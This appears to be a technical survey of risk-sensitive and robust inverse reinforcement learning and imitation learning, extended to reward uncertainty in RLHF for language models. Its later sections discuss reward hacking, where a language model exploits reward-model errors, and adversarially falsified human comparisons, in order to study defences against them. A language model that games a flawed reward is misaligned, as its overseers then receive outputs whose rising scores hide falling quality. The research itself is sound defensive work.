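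Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found that agents trained with GAIL often had more very bad runs than their demonstrators. Their method, RAIL, adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective, so the agent also has to improve its worst 10% of runs, as scored by GAIL's classifier. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the average true return over the worst 10% of runs was 1,348 for GAIL, 3,728 for RAIL and 2,675 for the demonstrator. RAIL also beat GAIL on this measure in the other four tasks. But each figure averages only five runs, the worst of 50.

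RAIL reduces bad runs however much risk the demonstrator was willing to take. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted the agent to match her attitude to risk instead. In their method, an adversary picks a reward that makes the following gap as large as possible:

(her mean − agent's mean) + k × (her CVaR − agent's CVaR).

Both CVaRs are taken over single runs, and k is the weight on risk. RAIL, by contrast, compares the agent's mix of mean and CVaR with the demonstrator's mean alone. Lacotte and colleagues proved that matching occupancy measures isn't enough to match risk. If two occupancy measures differ by δ, the CVaRs can differ by δ/(1−α) or more, which is 10δ at α = 0.9.

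They also could not reproduce GAIL's bad tails with the same code, and pointed out that the policy was the only source of randomness in those tasks, so they added noise in their own tests. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average return over the worst 30% of runs was 109 for GAIL, 163 for RAIL, 208 for the new method and 294 for the demonstrator. In a noisy pendulum task, none of the three methods came close to the demonstrator.

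CVaR at one level describes only part of a person's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli therefore try to match the whole distribution of the demonstrator's returns. They also show that a policy that depends only on the current state and time step may be unable to do this. Suppose a coin toss pays 10 or nothing, and the player may then stake 10 on a second toss. The demonstrator plays the second toss only if she won the first, so she never ends below 0. An imitator that plays the second toss half the time, regardless of the first result, has the same occupancy measure and the same mean return of 5, but ends at −10 one time in eight.

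Their solution lets the policy also depend on the reward collected so far, rounded to a multiple of a small number θ. Over H steps, the rounding adds at most Hθ to the distance between the agent's and the demonstrator's return distributions, measured as the average gap between their returns when each set is sorted from worst to best. One version counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each combination of state, time step and reward so far. This requires a known reward. For an unknown reward, Lazzati and Metelli ask the agent to match the demonstrator's return distribution under every possible reward, but their algorithm assumes a subroutine that solves the hard part of the optimisation.

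### Random rewards and unknown rewards

The reward for the same action can also vary. Handling a fragile object the same way might do no harm nine times and break it the tenth. A learner that considers only averages can't distinguish a 10% chance of −10 from a reward of −1 every time. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a distribution for the reward of each action. They look for distributions under which the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. In their main experiments, the learner then maximises its average return over the worst 5% of cases.

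Random rewards and unknown rewards add up differently. If each of 100 handlings has an independent 10% chance of a reward of −10, and otherwise a reward of 0, the total has a mean of −100 and a standard deviation of 30. In Bayesian IRL, the reward is fixed but unknown, so a 10% probability that handling has a reward of −10 applies to all 100 handlings together, and the total is either 0 or −1,000.

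Wu and colleagues' method starts from a prior and draws a new reward at every step. Where the demonstrations carry little information, the learned distribution stays close to the prior, so the method treats ignorance as noise that partly averages out over a run. This would make the agent overconfident on ground of unknown value, because one error there affects every step.

### Demonstrations from a different environment

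A demonstrator's environment may differ from the robot's. Suppose that at a bend, each can steer along the road or into a ditch. The demonstrator has worn tyres, so even when she steers along the road, she slides into the ditch 10% of the time. The robot has better tyres and never slides. If it has to match her occupancy measure, it must steer into the ditch on purpose 10% of the time. With a reward of 1 per step on the road, −1 per step in the ditch and γ = 0.9, this lowers its return from 9 to 7.2.

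The example is adapted from one by Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They address the problem by training the robot against an opponent that takes over the controls with probability p and makes the worst possible move. At p = 10%, the opponent causes all the slides needed to match the demonstrator, so the robot learns to steer along the road every time. After training, it drives without the opponent and earns the full 9.

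Viano and colleagues tested the idea on five grids, each with four actions that move the agent to a neighbouring cell. In four grids, each cell had its own reward. In the fifth, the reward was −2 near a blue object, 0 if a green object was also nearby, and −1 elsewhere. To create a mismatch between the demonstrator's environment and the learner's, they made some moves fail and send the agent to a random cell. The failure rate was 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% for the demonstrator and 0, 5 or 10% for the learner, giving 15 combinations.

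The demonstrator acted optimally in her own environment. The learner knew the dynamics of its own environment but not of hers, and saw only how often she visited each state. It didn't need her actions, since the best action may differ between the two environments. Viano and colleagues measured each policy's return under the true reward in the learner's environment. They compared their method with standard maximum entropy IRL and with the best policy for the true reward.

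The standard method's return fell as the demonstrator's failure rate rose. The robust method stayed close to the best policy, although it sometimes did slightly worse than the standard method when her failure rate was low. The researchers tried values of p from 5 to 20% and reported the best one, but a user who didn't know the true reward couldn't tell which value was best. They suggest estimating p from the difference between the two environments. For failure rates of 20% and 0, this gives a p of about 20%. Setting p too high slightly reduces performance, while setting it too low leaves the robot without enough protection against the mismatch.

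In every mismatch, only the amount of random movement changed, so the experiment doesn't cover changes such as reversed controls. The general theory also supports the robust method less strongly than the example suggests. The upper limit on the loss is usually higher for the robust method than for the standard one, because it includes an extra term that grows with p. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments and from examples like the worn tyres.

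### Inferring what the demonstrator believed

A demonstrator who walks around a puddle may dislike water, or she may wrongly believe that the puddle is deep. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) set out the problem of inferring her reward, her beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics together. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for large tasks. They look for the reward and the believed dynamics P̂ that maximise the average of

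log π(a|s) + κ log P̂(s′|s,a)

over the recorded steps. Here π is the policy that a demonstrator with this reward and these beliefs would follow, and κ expresses how accurate the researchers assume her beliefs to be. Without the second term, an attractive reward and an overly optimistic belief could explain the same action equally well.

A large κ makes the learner cautious as a side effect. It forces P̂ to be accurate on the recorded steps but leaves it free to vary elsewhere. The fit improves when the learner's best plan earns less under P̂, because the demonstrator then looks closer to optimal. The estimated dynamics therefore become pessimistic about actions that the data don't cover, and the learner avoids those actions.

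On a grid of 25 cells with one goal, Wei and colleagues represented the learner's reward as the probability that each cell was the goal. The true goal's probability was 21% at κ = 0.001, 43% at κ = 0.5 and 41% at κ = 10. At the lowest setting, P̂ also included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. In nine tests with simulated walking and running robots, Wei and colleagues' methods did best in six. In one other, they did clearly worse than an earlier method, probably because the data covered few of the demonstrator's paths and made the learner too cautious. The dynamics didn't change after training, so these tests measured robustness to limited data.

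Despite its Bayesian form, the method keeps only the most probable combination of reward and beliefs, so it doesn't hedge between rewards. Wei and colleagues say that approximate inference could provide a full posterior.

### Copying under disturbed dynamics

Two recent methods make a copied policy robust without inferring a reward. In *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025) let the next-state probabilities of each action shift by up to ρ, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. They proved that any policy's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1, then shifts by at most ρ/(1−γ). With ρ = 1%, this bound is 10% if γ = 0.9, but if γ = 0.99 it is 100%, the largest shift possible.

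Their learner copies recorded actions while an adversary puts more weight on the recorded steps that the learner copies badly. The weights must satisfy the flow constraints, which rule out patterns of visits that no dynamics could produce. Since the adversary can only reweight recorded steps, it can't prepare the learner for states missing from the data. The method also assumes that the demonstrator's actions are still the right ones to copy. If a bridge collapsed, the demonstrator would probably choose another route, but the learner would keep copying the old one.

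In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) distinguish drift caused by the learner's own mistakes from drift caused by disturbances such as wind. During training, an adversary chooses states within a certain distance of the demonstrated path, and the learner has to act there as the demonstrator would. Nobody recorded her actions in those states, so the method extrapolates them. If she steers 10° to the left and adds 2° for every metre she is too far right, the learner's target one metre to the right of her path is 12° to the left. A separate controller keeps the vehicle within the assumed distance, and a penalty during training discourages unsafe areas. In tests on a simulated drone, the method helps the drone stay on course, but it provides no way to check whether the course suits a new situation.

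### Why uncertain dynamics are harder to plan for

An uncertain reward affects only the objective of BROIL's linear programme, so planning for the worst case or the CVaR remains a convex problem. Uncertain dynamics affect the flow constraints, which contain the transition probabilities P.

To tie the occupancy measures uᵢ under the different hypotheses to a single policy, the planner has to require

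uᵢ(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σ uᵢ(s,b)

for every hypothesis i. This multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex.

For example, policy A goes left at the start and policy B goes right. If they reach a certain junction, A turns north and B turns south. Under one hypothesis, A reaches the junction 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and under the other these figures are reversed. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between A and B therefore turns north on 90% of its visits to the junction under the first hypothesis and on 10% under the second. A policy that looks only at the current state has a single probability of turning north there, so it can't reproduce both rates.

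Tractable methods usually avoid the problem by assuming that the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the rest. The planner can then work backwards one step at a time:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ min over P of Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

Viano et al. and Agrawal et al. both define their uncertain dynamics this way. Like planners that treat each cell's reward separately, the resulting planners are too pessimistic. Suppose a robot has to drive ten steps east and ten steps west in a steady wind that may blow east or west, and it loses 1 unit of reward for each step into the wind. It loses 10 in total whichever way the wind blows. But if the uncertainty is independent in each state, the adversary can turn the wind against the robot at every step, so the robot loses 20.

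### Combining the protections

Agrawal and colleagues' limit on the shift in occupancy can be combined with BROIL's guarantee because it holds for every policy and doesn't depend on the reward. If every sampled reward lies between 0 and 1, the changed dynamics can lower a policy's return by at most ρ/(1−γ)² under each hypothesis. The same limit applies to BROIL's score, which is a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR of these returns. With γ = 0.9, returns range from 0 to 10, and the score falls by at most 0.1 if ρ is 0.1%. If ρ is 10%, the limit is 10, which guarantees nothing because it equals the full range of returns.

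A policy is protected against both chance and a wrong reward if its protection against chance holds under each plausible reward. If a run has a 95% probability of going well under every reward in a set with 95% of the posterior probability, the overall probability of a good run is at least 90%. BROIL doesn't provide the probability that a single run goes well under a given reward, because it considers only average returns. Lacotte and colleagues' method addresses chance and an unknown reward together, but its adversary, like GAIL's, can choose rewards that the demonstrations make very improbable.

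Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the minimum in the step-by-step formula with CVaR over a posterior. Their general formula allows both the reward and the dynamics to be uncertain. They proved, for uncertain dynamics only, that the effect of this caution on the estimated return shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. Their agent learns from experience in the environment instead of from demonstrations.

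Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use a quantile instead of CVaR. They start with a low quantile, which makes the agent cautious, and raise it as data accumulate to encourage exploration. They assume a known reward but say the method can be extended to an unknown one.

Measuring risk at every step also changes what the agent guards against, because the formula in effect draws a new reward hypothesis at each step. Suppose a path crosses ten cells, each with a 10% probability of a reward of −10 and otherwise 0. At α = 0.9, the step-by-step method scores the path at −100. This is the correct CVaR of the total if one unknown number determines all ten rewards. If the rewards are independent, the correct value is only about −28.

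None of these methods infers a joint posterior over rewards and dynamics from demonstrations and hedges against uncertainty in both. PG-BROIL could in principle be adapted to do this by scoring its policy under sampled pairs of reward and dynamics. But it could no longer reuse the same practice runs for every hypothesis, so 20 models of the environment would require 20 sets of runs. The agent would also have to infer reward and dynamics together, because a detour around a puddle is evidence that the demonstrator dislikes water only if she knew the puddle was shallow.

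## Reward uncertainty in training language models

Training a language model involves no uncertainty about dynamics, because adding a word to a text always changes the text in the same way. The reward is uncertain, however, because it often comes from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred responses higher scores, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as Bayesian REX. The language model then generates responses, and training adjusts it to produce ones that score higher.

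Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the reward that makes the comparisons most probable is generally not unique. For example, adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Fixing the score of one reference response removes this ambiguity, but the comparisons still provide little information about kinds of response that nobody compared. During training, the language model may find responses that the reward model overrates. The language model's score then keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

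The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this training. With τ as the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × exp(r/τ).

If τ = 1 and one response scores 2 more than another, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about 7.4. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which grows as the response probabilities move away from that model's.

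### Ensembles in place of a posterior

Researchers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, instead of sampling rewards from a posterior. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the models' scores. Taking the mean corresponds to BROIL with λ = 1, and taking the minimum corresponds to maxmin. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean lies between the two, because it trades average reward against risk.

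Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

combined score = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where the average is over the reward models. This is another game against an adversary who shifts probability towards the models with low scores. CVaR limits how much the adversary can multiply each probability, whereas here the adversary pays a price for every shift, and τ sets the price. A very high price leaves the mean, and a price near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

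Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 4 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| τ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

At the lowest τ, the variance penalty gives a score below that of any reward model, which makes it more pessimistic than taking the minimum. Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for the adversary and the KL penalty, but note that the two settings serve different purposes and could have different values.

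### Where the analogy breaks

Ensemble members are not calibrated samples from a posterior. Coste and colleagues trained theirs on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The spread of their scores therefore reflects how much chance affects training, not how probable each reward is given the comparisons. If people prefer long answers even when those answers are no better, every member may learn to overrate them, and the ensemble will look certain. The spread is also hard to measure with few members. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the variance at about 71% for five models.

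Reward models can disagree about a response's score but agree on how much better it is than another response. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models that shared most of their network. On a scale of 1 to 20, the median variance in the score of a single response was between 3.8 and 5.1 in each of four test sets. For the difference between a good and a bad response, the median variance was 1.38 for chat and only 0.01 for reasoning, so on reasoning problems the models disagreed almost entirely about the zero point of the scale. Taking the minimum of raw scores can therefore favour whichever model scores everything low, a problem BROIL addresses with baseline regret. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses it when measuring worst-case performance by scaling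 the reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy.

Taking the minimum reward separately for each response is more cautious than maxmin over policies, just as assuming the worst reward separately in each cell of a grid is more cautious in planning. BROIL would average the reward over responses under each hypothesis before identifying the bad hypotheses.

The KL penalty also makes the language model cautious by keeping it close to familiar behaviour, regardless of what the reward models disagree about. An experiment therefore has to vary the penalty to show what hedging adds. The penalty also makes the scale of the reward matter, even with only one reward model, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten.

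### The first ensemble results

Coste and colleagues needed a true reward to measure overoptimisation, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to compare pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some tests they reversed 25% of the resulting preferences to imitate human disagreement. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these preferences.

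In the first test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Using an ensemble instead of a single reward model improved the final true score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with the partly reversed labels. With the partly reversed labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

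In the second test, the language model learned by reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final true score. These tests favour ensembles because the reversed labels were random, whereas a mistake that most people make would bias all five reward models in the same direction.

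Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues examined this weakness in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). According to Hahami and colleagues, they found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but the members can share failures. Using the ensemble's minimum score protects against an overrated response only if at least one reward model doesn't overrate it. They also reported that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is too small or its members are too alike.

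### The closest test to BROIL

There appears to be no published test of BROIL's own objective, a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR over a reward posterior, on a large language model. The closest is the work of Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, who maximise

λ × (score under a main reward) + (1 − λ) × (lowest score under five rewards).

They trained a reward model with five outputs, each giving a mean and a standard deviation, and used the output with the smallest standard deviation as the main reward. BROIL would use the average of all five. The second term, which takes a minimum over the outputs, is closer to BROIL, because with five equally probable rewards, the CVaR at any α of 0.8 or more is the lowest return. This comparison holds only if the minimum is taken after averaging over responses. The paper's formula does this, but its description of the training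 suggests a separate minimum for each response.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six values of λ and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. After 800 training steps, average accuracy was 2.42% higher at λ = 0.4 and 2.03% higher at λ = 0.6 than at λ = 1. On some benchmarks, continued training with λ = 1 made the model worse.

These benchmarks mainly measure abilities the model already had, so a method can score well by changing the model less. Another of their experiments, which replaced the rewards with random numbers, supports this explanation. Taking the minimum of five random rewards did less damage than using one, and giving every response the same reward did the least. The minimum of several random numbers varies less than a single one, so it changes the model less. The improvement may therefore come partly from weaker training rather than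 better protection against wrong rewards.

BROIL has not been tested on language models, but a test would need no new algorithm. RLHF already uses policy gradients, so a researcher could use Javed and colleagues' update by scoring the same responses under every reward model. Getting a good posterior would be harder, and five samples from it would be too few to distinguish α = 0.8 from α = 0.99.

### Changing less where the reward is uncertain

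Banerjee and colleagues measure risk as the probability that training produces a policy no better than the reference model under the true reward. Their paper first appeared in October 2024, but the current version cites work from 2025.

One approach is to treat the learned reward as the true reward plus normally distributed errors with covariance matrix Σ, which records how large the errors are and how they vary together. If training changes the response probabilities by d, the variance of the estimated gain is dᵀΣd. For small enough changes, limiting this variance provably gives a lower risk than any other limit of the same quadratic form, including the usual approximation to the KL penalty.

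This is close to what BROIL would do with the reference model as its baseline. If the posterior is normally distributed, CVaR at α = 0.95 is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, so BROIL's score would be the average gain over the reference model minus 2.06 × (1 − λ) standard deviations of that gain.

The practical method, risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), subtracts a baseline from each response's score and divides the result by the score's variance. Suppose one response scores 3 above the baseline with a variance of 4, and another scores 1 above it with a variance of 0.5. Their new scores are 0.75 and 2, so RAPO reinforces the second response more. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance instead of dividing would keep the first ahead, by 2.6 to 0.95. A response that scores 3 below the baseline with a variance of 4 gets −0.75, so RAPO discourages it less than it would without the division.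 The language model therefore stays closer to its previous behaviour where the reward is uncertain.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on two language models, with 20 reward models trained on about 9,700 human comparisons. Each run used one of the 20 reward models as the reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. A separate reward model served as the true reward. The table shows how often training failed to improve on the reference model at the tightest and loosest limits on KL divergence.

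| Method | Pythia-1.4B, limit 0.5 | Pythia-1.4B, limit 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, limit 0.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Variance penalty (0.1) | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| RAPO | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

RAPO's advantage is large for Qwen and, at the loosest limit, clear for Pythia. However, the measure counts any improvement as a success, so it doesn't show whether RAPO's gains were bigger or just more frequent. The reward models were also weak, which left RAPO more risk to remove than better ones would have. They matched people's choices in only 58.6% of new comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

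With five reward models instead of 20, RAPO's failure rate for Qwen at the tightest limit rose from 7.0% to 21.5%. Ordinary training doesn't use the variance, but its failure rate also rose, from 27.7% to 48.2%, so something besides the variance estimate must have differed between the tests. In a simpler simulation with known rewards, using a variance estimated from three samples gave worse results than ignoring the variance.

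The theory doesn't cover these language-model tests, because the changes it allows are too small for a computer to represent when responses are long. RAPO also ignores correlations between the errors for different responses. If a reward model overrates long answers, its errors on them don't average out. Hedging matters most in such cases, as it did for the robot on unknown ground.

### Covering several rewards instead of playing safe

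Uncertainty about the reward can also be a reason to give varied answers. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ROSA. The language model writes several responses, and ROSA takes the best score among them under each reward hypothesis, then averages these best scores over the hypotheses.

Suppose two rewards are equally probable. Answer A earns 1 under the first and 0 under the second, B does the reverse, and C earns 0.6 under both. BROIL always chooses C, which has the highest mean and no risk. With two responses, ROSA gives C a score of 0.6 and a random choice between A and B a score of 0.75, because the two responses include both A and B half the time. ROSA's choice is better if the user can pick between the two responses, while BROIL's is better if the user must act on a single response.

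In the main test of uncertain rewards, Gemma 2B, a small language model, learned to solve mathematics problems with eight judges per problem. Each judge rewarded only responses that matched its target answer. Either six, three or one of the judges had the correct target, and the model didn't know which. GX-Chen and colleagues report that ROSA was more robust to wrong judges than ordinary training, or training on the judges' minimum score or their mean score minus one standard deviation. The model trained with ROSA was also more likely to find a correct answer within a given number of attempts at unseen competition problems.

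The cautious methods were unlikely to succeed in this test. A response can't match two different targets, so its minimum score is 0 whenever the judges disagree, and the learner gets no signal. If three of the eight judges are right, a correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, and subtracting the second from the first gives a score of about −0.11. An answer that no judge accepts scores 0, so the penalty trains the model to avoid correct answers. The result shows that pessimism is a poor choice when the judges disagree about every good answer but agree about useless ones. It is weaker evidence about cases where disagreement signals danger.

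### Deliberately false comparisons

Someone may also corrupt the comparisons on purpose. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers an agent that compares each of its K runs with a fixed reference run, while an adversary reverses up to C of the answers. The agent gives less weight to comparisons involving combinations of features it knows little about, because a false answer there would distort its reward estimate most.

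They prove a limit on the agent's total loss compared with the best policy. Apart from constants and smaller terms, it grows with

√(K/(1−α)) + C/(1−α).

Replacing the mean with CVaR at α = 0.9 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the second by 10. False comparisons can therefore harm a cautious agent much more, because CVaR emphasises the few runs where the errors may lie. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted version consistently had a lower loss than the unweighted one.

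The CVaR here is taken over random variation between runs, not over reward hypotheses. To learn quickly, the agent plans optimistically, using the plausible reward under which it expects the best result. The analysis also assumes that the reward is linear in known features, which is rarely the case in language model training.

### Inferring a reward from a language model's answers

A language model can also be the demonstrator, as in knowledge distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. *X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026) applies AVRIL, the fast approximation to Bayesian IRL, to the teacher's answers. It fits a distribution over the rewards the teacher may have learned from, and penalises the student if its own probabilities imply rewards that are unlikely under that distribution.

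The gains were mostly small. With a teacher of 780 million parameters and a student of 77 million, adding the reward distribution to the strongest version of the method raised the summary score from 13.62 to 13.81 and the translation score from 26.61 to 26.73. Arithmetic accuracy stayed at 12.35%. In another test, students learned only from Llama-2-7B's written answers. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new student's summaries 48.3% of the time and those of a student trained without the reward distribution 43.0% of the time. In arithmetic, the figures were 48.9% and 48.3%.

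Cai and Yuan use the reward distribution to guide the imitation, not to prepare for rewards under which the student would do badly. Better scores on these tasks don't show that the distribution is accurate, and AVRIL's distribution was far too narrow in small grids where researchers could check it. In their arithmetic experiment, Kim and colleagues also inferred rewards from demonstrations for a language model, but they used a set of feasible rewards without assigning probabilities to them.
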